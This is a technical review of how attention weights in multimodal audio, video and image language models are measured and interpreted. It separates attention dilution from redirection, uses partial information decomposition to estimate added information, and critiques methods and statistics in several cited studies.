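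Research on the brain already has closely matched pairs of multimodal and unimodal models. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) uses neural networks to predict recordings from electrodes in the brains of seven patients who watched films. If a network trained on pictures and text predicts an electrode's signal better than one trained on pictures alone, that part of the brain may combine vision and language. The fairest comparison used two image networks, SLIP-Combo and SLIP-SimCLR, with the same architecture, number of parameters and training dataset. SLIP-SimCLR learned only from the images, while SLIP-Combo also learned to match them with their captions. The match isn't complete, because learning from captions added a second training objective and there was no version with shuffled captions.

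The researchers divided the four seconds around each word or scene change into 161 overlapping time bins. They resampled these events 1,000 times and refitted the predictions each time, using the same resampled events for every network to remove the variation that the networks share. To compare two networks on an electrode, they resampled the time bins and corrected for multiple comparisons by controlling the false discovery rate. SLIP-Combo did better on 218 of 1,090 electrodes for word-aligned events and on 73 for scene-aligned events, but only 28 electrodes passed both tests.

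Resampling the time bins probably makes the comparison look more certain than it is. Each bin averages 200 milliseconds of activity and starts 25 milliseconds after the one before, so neighbours share seven eighths of their data. Only 20 non-overlapping windows of that length fit in four seconds. Even if the noise were independent from one 25-millisecond slice to the next, treating the 161 bins as independent would make the intervals nearly three times too narrow. The comparison also used only one pretrained network of each kind, so the random seed could explain SLIP-Combo's advantage on some electrodes.

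## Redirected attention and added information

Suppose researchers have trained enough copies of a model to show that adding video changes attention more than retraining does. If the model concatenates audio and video tokens, the video tokens may only have taken some attention from the audio, or the model may also favour different moments of the audio. Either way, the change doesn't show whether the video supplied anything the audio lacked.

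### Attention share and within-modality profile

Adding video tokens to a clip of four audio tokens could change the audio tokens' attention weights from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05), with the other 0.5 going to the video.

The attention share of the audio is the total attention on all its tokens. The within-modality profile is what remains after dividing by that share. If $p_j$ is the attention profile and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of audio tokens, then

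$$a = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} p_j, \qquad \tilde{p}_j = \frac{p_j}{a}$$

Here the share $a$ has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the within-modality profile $\tilde{p}$ is still (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Adding the video has diluted the attention to the audio without changing how that attention is distributed within the audio.

Suppose instead that the audio weights had become (0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2). The audio share is again 0.5, but the within-modality profile is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), so the attention is both diluted and redirected. The total variation between the old and new profiles is 0.4. Attention can also be redirected with almost no dilution. If the video receives only 0.01 of the attention and the audio weights are (0.099, 0.198, 0.297, 0.396), the profile still changes by 0.4. Any share can occur with any profile, so neither can be inferred from the other.

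Subtracting the raw weights mixes dilution with redirection. In the diluted case the differences are −0.2, −0.15, −0.1 and −0.05, which looks as if attention had moved away from the start of the clip. Total variation over all tokens, with the audio-only model's missing video tokens set to zero, is 0.5 for the diluted case and 0.6 for the redirected one, so most of the 0.6 comes from dilution.

A model that concatenates features, such as the recogniser of Foley and colleagues, has no separate video tokens to draw attention away. The joint tokens' share of attention is therefore always 1, so every change in the attention profile counts as redirection.

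### What happens when the scores stay the same

The softmax explains why dilution alone preserves the profile. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score that position $i$ gives to token $j$, and $Z_i$ for the sum of $\exp(s_{im})$ over all audio tokens $m$. With audio alone, the weight is $\alpha_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij})/Z_i$. Video tokens add their own sum, $V_i$, to the denominator:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{Z_i + V_i} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{Z_i}{Z_i + V_i}$$

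The last factor is the same for every audio token, so it cancels when one audio weight is divided by another:

$$\frac{\alpha'_{ij}}{\alpha'_{ik}} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{ik}) = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}}$$

Averaging attention over positions or heads can create apparent redirection even when no score has changed, which cannot happen for one position in one head. Suppose one position divides its attention between two audio tokens as (0.8, 0.2) and another as (0.2, 0.8), which gives an average of (0.5, 0.5). With video added, the first position keeps 90% of its attention on the audio and the second keeps 30%. The average audio weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are now (0.65, 0.35) because the first position counts for more. Rescaling each position's audio weights in each head before averaging removes this effect, but a position with 1% of its attention on the audio then counts as much as one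 with 99%.

In practice, attention scores rarely stay the same when an input is added. Two separately trained models have different query and key matrices. Within a single model, the query and key vectors contain information from the video after the first layer. Many language models also use rotary position embeddings, which make a score depend on the distance between two tokens. *Improving Visual Token Reduction via Rectifying Distortions for Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference* (2026) reports that when most image tokens are deleted and the rest keep their original positions, attention shifts towards the text, which is closer to the attending token.

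In an example from *VisiPruner* (2025), researchers deleted the attention sinks among the image tokens, which had held 0.053 of the attention. The sinks in the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of the text, gained 0.051. Under the formula, if the remaining tokens' scores don't change, they receive the freed attention in proportion to what they already have. To gain that much, the system prompt sinks would need to have held about 90% of all attention beforehand, which is high but possible for sinks.

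In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave an audio-language model five or ten copies of the same audio tokens, which adds no content. They divided the attention on an average text token by the attention on an average audio token. In the last two layers, this ratio rose from 1.16 to 6.73 with five copies and 8.70 with ten, so the attention scores must have changed. They attribute the rise to attention spreading thinly over redundant tokens.

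But in a single head with unchanged scores, adding the copies reduces attention to text tokens and original audio tokens by the same proportion, so the ratio would stay at 1.16. Averaging over heads can raise the ratio, because heads that ignore audio keep their attention on the text while other heads spread theirs over the copies. Even then, five copies can raise it at most fivefold, to 5.8, which is below the measured 6.73.

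### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

We can use mutual information to describe whether the video adds anything. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, usually in bits. One bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Let $Y$ be the answer, $A$ the audio and $V$ the video.

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition, which divides what the audio and video together reveal about the answer into four parts. Redundant information $R$ is available from either modality. Unique information is available only from the audio ($U_A$) or only from the video ($U_V$). Synergistic information $S$ is available only from the two combined.

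$$I(Y;A,V) = R + U_A + U_V + S, \qquad I(Y;A) = R + U_A$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the information that video adds to audio:

$$U_V + S = I(Y;A,V) - I(Y;A) = I(Y;V \mid A)$$

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures what the video reveals about the answer to somebody who already has the audio.

The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or. The audio contains one random bit, the video contains another, and the answer is whether they differ. Either bit alone leaves both answers equally likely, but the two together determine the answer. A model with only the video would perform at chance, so a researcher might discard the video as useless, even though adding it to the audio provides a full bit of information about the answer. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses this case, and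 another in which the answer is "yes" only if both bits are 1, to check two methods of estimating the four parts.

| Where the answer comes from | $R$ | $U_A$ | $U_V$ | $S$ | Added by video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video both contain it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the video contains it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Yes" only if both bits are 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Yes" if the bits differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

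Researchers don't agree on how to measure the separate parts. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no measure can combine three properties that ordinary mutual information has: being non-negative, staying the same when the outcomes are relabelled, and obeying the chain rule. Under the chain rule, the information about two facts is the information about one plus the information about the other given the first.

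This dispute does not affect how much information video adds. Suppose a speaker says *p*, *b*, *t* or *d* with equal probability, the sound reveals only the voicing, and the video reveals only whether the lips or the tongue tip closes. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) proposes a definition under which each modality has one unique bit and there is no redundancy or synergy. Williams and Beer's original measure gives one redundant bit, one synergistic bit and no unique information, because it compares how much each source reveals about an outcome and ignores whether they reveal the same thing. Under both definitions, video adds $U_V + S$, which is one bit.

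A more practical choice is whether $Y$ is the correct answer or the model's own output. The decomposition describes the data in the first case, and in the second it describes what the model's decisions statistically depend on, whether they are right or wrong.

### What the decomposition finds in multimodal language models

In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the model's output as $Y$. They asked three models questions about videos of musical performances. 1,800 of the questions mainly need the sound, 1,800 mainly need the picture, and 1,800 need both, such as whether the violin is playing the higher pitch.

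For each question, they recorded the model's probabilities for the answer options. They then replaced the audio vectors with random noise of the same mean and spread, recorded the probabilities again, and did the same for the video. The question stayed the same throughout, so the results describe only what the audio and video contribute to answering it.

To separate the parts, they used one of the two estimation methods of Liang and colleagues. A small neural network searches for a joint distribution in which audio and video together reveal as little as possible about the answer, while each modality keeps its own relation to it. The real joint information minus this minimum is the synergy, and the other parts follow by subtraction. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B were:

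| Questions that need | Unique to video | Unique to audio | Synergy | Redundancy | Accuracy | Accuracy without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly sound | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.001 | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| Mainly picture | 1.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Both | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.004 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

On the questions that need both audio and video, video adds 1.74 to audio (1.42 + 0.32), and audio adds 0.97 to video. Synergy, at 0.32, makes up only 13% of the total. The other two models have even less synergy on these questions, 0.21 and 0.22. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models combine sound and picture weakly and depend more on the picture. In a separate test, swapping the videos between questions lowered accuracy much more than swapping the soundtracks.

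The absolute values are doubtful. Fang and colleagues describe questions with two or four options, and no input can provide more than 1 bit about a choice between two or 2 bits about a choice among four. Yet on the questions that need both modalities, the parts sum to 2.39. The near-absence of redundancy is also odd for music videos, where viewers can often both see and hear which instrument is playing. As they acknowledge, replacing a modality with noise only approximates a model that never received it, and this could distort the unique parts. The dominance of the picture is more credible than any single value because the swapping test also supports it.

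The amount of information also depends on the question. In one example, Fang and colleagues kept the sound and picture the same but changed the question from "Is the violin playing the high pitch?" to "Which instrument is being played?", and synergy in the later layers fell substantially.

There is some evidence that these estimates track behaviour. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied a similar method to 26 models that read images and text. Models with more synergy tended to lose more accuracy when the researchers removed the image, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 on two benchmarks. The correlations were 0.46 and 0.40 on two others, where the models relied more on knowledge from language. Some correlation is expected because the synergy estimate uses the model's answers with the image replaced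 by noise. Neither team compared its estimates with attention weights.

### Four combinations of attention and information

An added input can change a model's attention profile, give it new information, or do both. For example, a recogniser that concatenates audio and video features might have to tell *p* from *t* when both are equally likely. The difference becomes audible at the release, when the lips or tongue tip open. The video may show well before the release which of them is closed, or only at the release if the view is poor. The audio may be clean, or a cough may hide the release in a random half of the recordings.

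| Recordings | Film shows the closure early | Film shows it only at the release |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Attention can move earlier; no information added | Attention stays; no information added |
| Cough in half of them | Attention can move earlier; 0.5 bits added | Attention stays; 0.5 bits added |

When the recordings are clean and the film shows the closure early, the film is redundant because the sound already provides the one bit needed to tell *p* from *t*. The film only provides it sooner. Training may still lead the model to attend to the earlier moment. Its attention profile would then change, and might look just like that of a model that needs the film because of the coughs.

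Visual cues in speech often arrive before the sound, but not always. In the stimuli for *The visual speech head start improves perception*, the mouth starts to move 60 milliseconds before the sound in "drive" and 100 milliseconds before it in "last", but the sound of "known" starts 100 milliseconds before any visible movement. An early cue adds information if the model has to answer before the sound arrives, as in live captioning with very little delay. Foley and colleagues' recogniser processes complete clips, so it gains no such advantage from an early cue.

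With coughs and a late view, the opposite happens. The audio model attends to the release because the evidence is there in the clean half of the recordings. A model with film can attend to the same moment with the same weight, since the vector at that moment now contains the film features too. A comparison of attention profiles would then show no difference, even though the film adds information. The sound alone provides half a bit on average and allows 75% correct answers, because the model has to guess whenever there is a cough. With the film, the model can get every answer right.

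When the recordings are clean and the view is late, the film repeats what the sound already provides at the same moment, so neither attention nor information needs to change. Retraining alone may still change attention.

Under token concatenation, the attention share is no better than the profile at indicating added information. In their work on text dominance, Wu and colleagues sorted questions about images by how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention favoured text tokens over image tokens. Removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10% on the one-fifth of questions where attention favoured text most, but raised it from 15% to 20% on the one-fifth where attention favoured text least. The model therefore gave image tokens the least attention, relative to text, on the questions where the image helped most.

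### Does adding video force a model to attend to different information?

Foley and colleagues concluded from their comparison that adding video can "force the model to attend to different information". The inference needs four premises:

1. The two models' attention differs because one of them receives film.
2. A difference in attention means that the models draw on different moments.
3. Different moments provide different information about the phoneme.
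4. The model could not have used the film without changing its attention.

The best evidence for the conclusion is where the differences occur. They are generally larger near the edges of phonemes, and in "a roll" the multimodal model's attention peaks at the start of the *a*, when the tongue is already moving towards the *r*. If the film had no influence, a peak just where the film provides early evidence would be a coincidence.

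The strength of this evidence depends on how regularly movement precedes sound. *The Natural Statistics of Audiovisual Speech* reports that the mouth starts to move 100 to 300 milliseconds before the voice. Schwartz and Savariaux (2014), in *No, There Is No 150 ms Lead of Visual Speech*, object that such long leads are typical of isolated syllables and the beginnings of utterances. For connected speech, they estimate a range from sound leading by 40 milliseconds to sound lagging by 200. These figures are for visible movements of the face, and an MRI film may show the tongue moving earlier. Still, if the lead varies this much, the change in attention should vary with it, and should be small or reversed for sounds that precede their movements, but Foley and colleagues don't test this.

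It is uncertain whether film caused the difference, because there was only one model of each kind and the two had different widths. A direct test would be to retrain several copies with the film delayed by 100 milliseconds and everything else unchanged. If the timing of the film determines where attention peaks, the peaks should move later too.

Attention weights correspond only loosely to moments because the model also uses convolutions. Two convolutions can carry information across 30 frames, or about 300 milliseconds, before the last layer's attention. The start and the middle of a short *a* are much closer together than that, so a model that attends to the start and one that attends to the middle may retrieve largely the same content.

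Even if the moments do contain different sounds and movements, they may provide the same information about the phoneme. An early view of the tongue and a later sound can both identify an *r*, as in the redundant case above. Foley and colleagues didn't measure information, and their error rates can't show whether the film added any. Adding an input can never reduce the information available about the answer, so the higher error rate with film shows only that the model used its inputs less well.

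"Force" is the weakest part of the claim. The convolutions can carry film evidence from 300 milliseconds earlier to the position that the audio model already attends to. That is longer than the longest lead Schwartz and Savariaux estimate for connected speech, so the model could use most early cues without moving its attention. It could also give the film features weights near zero and attend almost exactly as the audio model does. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that, in one training run with film, the model came to attend to different positions, and that in "a roll" some of these coincide with movements that could help identify the next sound.

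## Adding an input to a model that is already trained

Foley and colleagues had to train two recognisers because feature concatenation fixes the length of the vector at each moment, and half of that vector would be missing without the film. Models that concatenate tokens accept a sequence of any length. A researcher can run such a model on a recording and a question, insert the tokens of a video, and run it again with the same weights, so differences caused by retraining don't affect the comparison. If the model always picks its most likely next word, repeated runs also give practically the same attention.

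The result then holds for one training run, and another run might have produced a model that responds to the video differently. This design also answers a different question from the one Foley and colleagues asked. Removing the video from a model trained with it shows how that model performs without it. A model trained without video may have learned to get from the sound what the first model gets from the picture. A third design compares a language model before and after training on images. The weights still differ, but the second model starts from the first model's weights, so the two are much more alike than two models trained from scratch.

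### What else changes with the input

Extra tokens take a share of the attention and can push later tokens to new positions, so they can dilute or redirect attention whatever they contain. In a text generator, the causal mask limits which positions this can affect. Suppose the audio comes first, then the video, then the question. The audio positions can't attend to anything after them, so their weights are the same with and without the video, and only the question and the answer can attend to the audio differently. If the video comes first, the weights at every audio position can change. The order of the prompt can therefore change the size of the effect in an attention profile averaged over all positions.

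*Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* gives an idea of how much redirection to expect from a change in another input. Changing the question about a recording redirected some of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's attention, but most of the top audio tokens stayed the same. For each question, the researchers identified the quarter of the audio tokens that received the most attention from the end of the prompt. The sets for two questions had 71% of their combined tokens in common, which means that each shared about 83% of its members with the other. Random sets of this size would share about 25%.

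Blanking an input instead of removing it keeps the token count fixed. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) tried both methods on the images in worked examples that precede a question. Most models did about as well with black images as with the real ones. Removing the images made Idefics2 worse, probably because it was trained on documents that alternate images and text, but improved the LLaVA models and one version of InstructBLIP. Removing an image changes the prompt's format as well as its content, and a model may react to either.

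Input length also affects which attention heads find relevant information. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that find a relevant passage or picture in a long document. For each head, they added up the attention from the question to the relevant tokens, then subtracted the result for the same document with "N/A" in place of the question, to remove attention that those tokens receive whatever the question is. They picked the top 5% of heads in six models, once with inputs of about 8,000 tokens and once with 128,000. Of these, 60% of the image-finding heads and 71% of the text-finding heads were the same at both lengths. Adding a long video could therefore change which heads find evidence in the original input just by making the total input longer.

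### Attention as inputs accumulate

*C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) measured how the split of attention between text, audio and images changes as questions involve more modalities. Its benchmark has about 3,400 questions of two types. Composition questions spread the evidence over several inputs. For example, a silent video may show someone washing and then chopping vegetables while the narrator begins with the chopping, and the model has to name the step the narrator left out. In conflict questions, one input contradicts another, as when a voice gives the wrong cause for a visible accident. The questions fall into four tiers by the modalities they combine.

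Mukherjee and colleagues could record attention in four models. They asked each model to describe the audio and the image, averaged the attention of the generated words over all heads, and added it up by modality. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and 7B and Phi-4-Multimodal, which they call "audio-bypass" models, gave audio and images together only 11–13% of the attention. Gemma-3n, which they call "fusion-attentive", gave 15.1% to audio and 11.5% to images. Attention was most concentrated on one modality a little past the middle of the network in Gemma-3n, and in the first third in the other three models.

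The paper gives three different values for the text share, so its size is uncertain. It is 87–95% in the abstract, 90–95% in a figure caption for the audio-bypass models, and almost 87% in the main text for the same models. The main-text value includes the chat template's formatting tokens, so the share of the text alone can't be as high as 90%. None of these values fits Gemma-3n, whose text share would be about 73%.

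The label "audio-bypass" describes only a model's attention. Mukherjee and colleagues also decoded the vectors at the audio positions and checked how often one of the ten most likely words matched the content of the sample. By this measure, the three models labelled audio-bypass had recognisable content at more of their audio positions (19% and 23% in the two Qwen models, 16% in Phi-4) than Gemma-3n (13%), which attends to the audio most.

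Attention to audio rose from tier 1 to tier 2 and fell again at tier 3. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that sound provides useful time markers once there is a video to follow, and that the still image added in tier 3 then competes with both. But the tiers contain different questions with different recordings, so this doesn't compare the same audio with and without other inputs. Running each tier 3 question several times, first with the audio alone and then with the other inputs added one by one, would keep the audio constant.

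The researchers masked the video positions because attention tables for video would have exceeded the available memory. Ignoring those positions only in the final tally would have saved no memory, which suggests that the model didn't process the video at all. If so, helping the model follow the video can't explain why the audio received more attention. According to the paper's overview, tier 2 has no images, and their absence alone could raise the audio share. If text, audio and image hold 80%, 8% and 12% of the attention, removing the image raises the audio share to 9.1% without any change in the scores.

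It is unclear what each tier contains, because the vegetable question belongs to tier 1, although the overview lists no video there. At tier 3, all four models gave audio more attention on conflict questions than on composition questions, the reverse of tier 1. But tier 3 has only 47 composition questions, all built from one template, so the template may explain the reversal.

Averaged over the tiers, the three attention shares looked nearly identical for the two types of question, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every model. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude from this that models deal with conflict after the attention step. But the similarity would be high in any case, because the text share is much larger than the other two. For example, shares of (0.87, 0.08, 0.05) and (0.87, 0.05, 0.08) have a cosine similarity of 0.999, although audio's share falls by more than a third. Also,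 the prompt for this measurement asked for a description, so the model had no conflict to resolve.

### Does broader attention go with correct answers?

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether attention spread more evenly over the modalities goes with correct answers. They measured the spread by its entropy, averaged over the middle layers:

$$H = -\sum_{m} p_m \log_2 p_m$$

Here $p_m$ is the share of attention that modality $m$ (text, audio or image) receives. The entropy is 0 if one modality receives all the attention and 1.58 bits if all three receive equal shares. The table gives the average entropy on correctly answered questions minus the average on wrongly answered ones, in bits, with 95% bootstrap intervals.

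| Model | Conflict questions | Composition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | +0.168 (0.140 to 0.197) | +0.016 (−0.011 to 0.042) |
| Gemma-3n | +0.052 (0.016 to 0.088) | +0.050 (0.011 to 0.091) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | +0.053 (0.020 to 0.088) | +0.090 (0.055 to 0.123) |

Five of the six intervals lie above zero. These differences are signed, so they could have been zero or negative, unlike the absolute differences in the speech studies. Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that concentrating attention too early leads to failure.

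The entropy gap between correct and wrong answers may also come from a different mix of tiers. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got 12% of the conflict questions in tier 2 right and 66% of those in tier 3. Given the number of questions in each tier, tier 2 supplies about 18% of the model's correct answers on conflict questions and 48% of its wrong ones. Tier 2 questions have no image, so attention is split between only text and audio, and its entropy can't exceed 1 bit. With shares of 87% for text, 8% for audio and 5% for the image, removing the image lowers the entropy from 0.68 to 0.42 bits. The mix of tiers alone would then produce a gap of about 0.08 bits, nearly half of the 0.168 in the table.

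On composition questions, 42% of this model's correct answers and 47% of its wrong ones come from tier 2. The same calculation predicts a gap of 0.01 bits, close to the observed 0.016. The mix of tiers can't fully explain the gap, though, because Gemma-3n also shows one on composition questions, and its correct and wrong answers come from the tiers in almost the same proportions. Comparing correct and wrong answers within each template would remove this confound. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether broader attention helps a model answer or is just more common on easier questions.

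### The same passage, heard or read

*Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (September 2026) compares speech, page and text with the same content. The 40 passages come from reading exams, and each has one multiple-choice question that is the same for all three forms. The researchers limited the speech to 90 seconds and shortened the page and the text to match. They measured attention at the second layer, where programs that discard unneeded tokens often do so.

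| Model | Form of the passage | Tokens | Attention share | Attention per token | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Speech | 1,170 | 10.2% | 0.0087% | 32 of 40 |
| | Page | 1,080 | 4.4% | 0.0041% | 31 of 40 |
| | Text | 318 | 25.9% | 0.0806% | 33 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Speech | 2,250 | 23.2% | 0.0103% | 29 of 40 |
| | Page | 1,426 | 10.8% | 0.0077% | 30 of 40 |
| | Text | 318 | 25.0% | 0.0780% | 30 of 40 |
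| Phi-4-Multimodal | Speech | 1,125 | 11.7% | 0.0104% | 30 of 40 |
| | Page | 1,792 | 10.6% | 0.0059% | 31 of 40 |

In Qwen3-Omni-30B, speech received 2.3 times as much attention as the page, and it received more on every one of the 40 passages. Text received 9.2 times as much per token as speech. These two ratios measure different things. The attention share of a passage is the number of its tokens, $n$, times the average attention per token, $\bar{p}$:

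$$a = n\,\bar{p}$$

Speech and page have similar numbers of tokens in this model, so they compare much the same way whether we measure total share of attention or attention per token. Text and speech have different numbers of tokens, so the two measures give different results. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the passage receives almost the same share of attention whether it is given as speech or as text, but each text token receives 7.5 times as much attention as each audio token. Depending on the measure, a researcher could correctly report that this model attends equally to speech and text or that it strongly prefers text.

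An input's share of attention depends on how many tokens it has as well as how much attention each token receives. In their study of text dominance, Wu and colleagues found that image tokens together received 54.4% of the attention in the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the average text token received 33 times as much as the average image token. Mukherjee and colleagues report shares without token counts, so readers can't tell from those shares how strongly their models favour a text token over an audio token.

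Attention per token depends on how finely an encoder divides its input. The same 90 seconds of speech become 2,250 tokens in one Qwen model and 1,170 in the other. Wu and colleagues showed that repeating tokens, which adds no new content, can reverse which type of token receives more attention. In a model that reads descriptions of networks, each network token at first received five times as much attention as a text token. After they repeated the network tokens ten times, the average text token received 1.35 times as much attention as a network token.

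Neither measure tracked how well the models used the passage. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B gave the page less than half the attention it gave the text, yet answered 30 of 40 questions correctly from each. The experiment had no condition without a passage, so the model may have been able to answer some of those questions without one. The distance between the start of the passage and the question also differs across the three forms. Because no model received two forms together, the experiment shows how much attention models give each form on its own, but not how much text reduces attention to speech when both are present.

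Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, also gave models the same problems as sentences or as images. The task was to find the odd one out in a group of objects, by colour or by shape, and worked examples showed which mattered. Without examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 38.8% of the problems from text and 45.2% from images. With four examples, it solved 88.4% from text but only 63.6% from images.

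Attention to the images in the examples doesn't explain why some answers are right and others wrong. In the middle layers, the label of each example attended most strongly to the correct object in its image, whether the model's final answer was right or wrong. Finding the right part of an image may well be necessary for a correct answer, but it doesn't guarantee one. Wang and Li conclude that the model connects labels with images but often fails to apply the rule to the new problem.

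### Replacing the text after an image

An experimenter can also keep the number and position of the tokens fixed and change only what they contain. Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Language*, did this inside the model. They sorted the internal vectors from 2,000 photographs with a short prompt into 256 groups and averaged each group. At layer 12, they then replaced the vector of every text token after the image with the nearest average, which preserves the text's rough character but removes its details.

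They illustrate the effect on attention with one item in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model sees four pictures and has to pick the one most likely to be a real photograph. Attention to the pictures, measured from the position where the model chooses its answer, changed as follows:

| Layer | Original text | Replaced text | Heads that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.84% | 4.50% | 14 of 28 |
| 20 | 3.86% | 9.43% | 15 of 28 |
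| 22 | 3.63% | 11.09% | 16 of 28 |

Attention to the pictures tripled at layer 22, but the model chose the first picture in both runs, when the right answer was the second. It answered correctly only when Paruchuri and colleagues combined the two runs by pushing the original output further away from the output with replaced text. The extra attention was evidently not enough to make the model use the pictures correctly.

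Only about half the heads contributed to the rise, so some of them must have gained a great deal. This result comes from one item, which Paruchuri and colleagues call illustrative. They also measured attention from a position in the replaced text, so the query comes from an altered vector. The image may have gained attention because the text became less informative, or because the altered query happens to match the image tokens better.

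Across seven models and six visual tasks, replacing the text lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on average, while doing the same to the image tokens at layer 16 lowered it by 6.5. Part of the larger loss occurs because the replaced text includes the question and the answer options, so the model has less information about what it was asked.

### Before and after training on images

Language models that learn to read images often get worse at text-only tasks. In *WINGS*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used attention to explain this side effect. They trained the language model Qwen1.5 on images and found that its scores fell on 12 of 16 text-only tests. Its score dropped from 60.9% to 51.2% on MMLU, a broad exam, and from 71.1% to 57.7% on a reading comprehension test.

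Zhang and colleagues suspected that images disturb the attention to the text around them. For each layer $\ell$, they added up the attention to all text before the image, $b_\ell$, and to all text after it, $c_\ell$. This gives two curves over the depth of the network. Their measure of attention shift uses the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the curves, averaged over many inputs:

$$\text{shift} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(b, c)\big]$$

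The shift is 0 if attention to the two stretches of text rises and falls together from layer to layer, and 2 if attention to one always rises as attention to the other falls. Across more than 100 multimodal models, those with a larger shift tended to lose more of their text-only ability.

This comparison covers only models that have learned to read images. The original language model can't process images, so it has no such curves. The measure also ignores the amount of attention. If a model's attention to the later text fell to a tenth in every layer, the shape of the curve would stay the same, and so would the shift. Zhang and colleagues also measured attention on prompts with images, whereas the lost ability concerns prompts without them, where there is no image to draw attention away from the text.

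The link could have a common cause, since training that changes the weights a lot is likely to disturb both attention and old skills. Zhang and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. To compensate for the shift, Zhang and colleagues added separate modules for images and text to each layer, which brought the MMLU score back to 60.5%. But LoRA, a standard method that restricts how far training can change the weights, reached 59.7% without them, although it did worse on questions about images. A lower learning rate also preserved text skills at the expense of visual ones.

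Much of the later work looks at outputs, weights and individual heads instead. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) trained a model to read images and answer in Basque, and tried the common remedy of mixing text-only examples into the training. When 17% of the examples were text-only, the model's text-only performance improved but remained considerably below that of the original language model. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) suggests that some apparent forgetting is a temporary change in how a model answers. After training on a narrow counting task, models could no longer caption images properly, but they recovered after training on more varied medical questions unrelated to captions. If they had lost the skill, this training probably would not have restored it. However, this evidence is about captions and may not apply to the text-only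 skills in *WINGS*.

Li and colleagues compared individual heads in the text-only Qwen3-8B and in Qwen3-VL-8B, its successor with vision. Heads can be matched by their position in the network because the second model inherited them from the first. On 128 text questions, 46 of the 58 heads best at finding the relevant passage were the same in both models, compared with about three expected by chance. Most of these heads therefore kept their role after training on images. The similar figure for Gemma 3, 34 of 39, comes from comparing versions before and after training to follow instructions, so it doesn't show the effect of adding vision.

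The changes that do occur may be concentrated in a few parts of the model. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's internal features at successive stages of training on images. Some features came to respond mainly to visual input, and the researchers traced those that encode spatial relations to a small group of attention heads. An average over all heads could easily miss such a change.

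*Model-Dowser* (2026) reports that the ranking of a model's weights by importance is almost the same with and without an image in the input. The test images were random pixels with the average colours of ordinary photographs, so the result is weak evidence about pictures that contain something to recognise.

The 12 heads in which the two Qwen models differ may not all be an effect of vision, since any further training changes a model somewhat, even on text alone. Separating the two effects would require training Qwen3-8B on text for just as long and counting how many of its 58 heads remain.

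## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

Foley and colleagues' conclusion depends on the assumption that two models with different attention rely on different moments of the recording. Many researchers make the same assumption. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review of explanation methods for multimodal models with attention, reports that most studies that look inside a model for an explanation use its attention weights. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether these weights explain a model's output. The dispute began over text classifiers with a single attention layer.

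### Predictions that survive a change of attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations mainly on LSTMs that read a text in both directions and produce one vector $h_t$ per word. An attention layer averages these vectors with weights $\alpha_t$, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

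To test the first expectation, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with the change in output after deleting a word. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two measures rank the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On film reviews, attention correlated with gradients at 0.37 and with the effect of deletion at about 0.30. On newsgroup posts, its correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. Gradients and deletion usually agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, attention and gradients correlated at about 0.65 on the same reviews. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM weakens the correlation, because each of its vectors can contain information from every word in the text.

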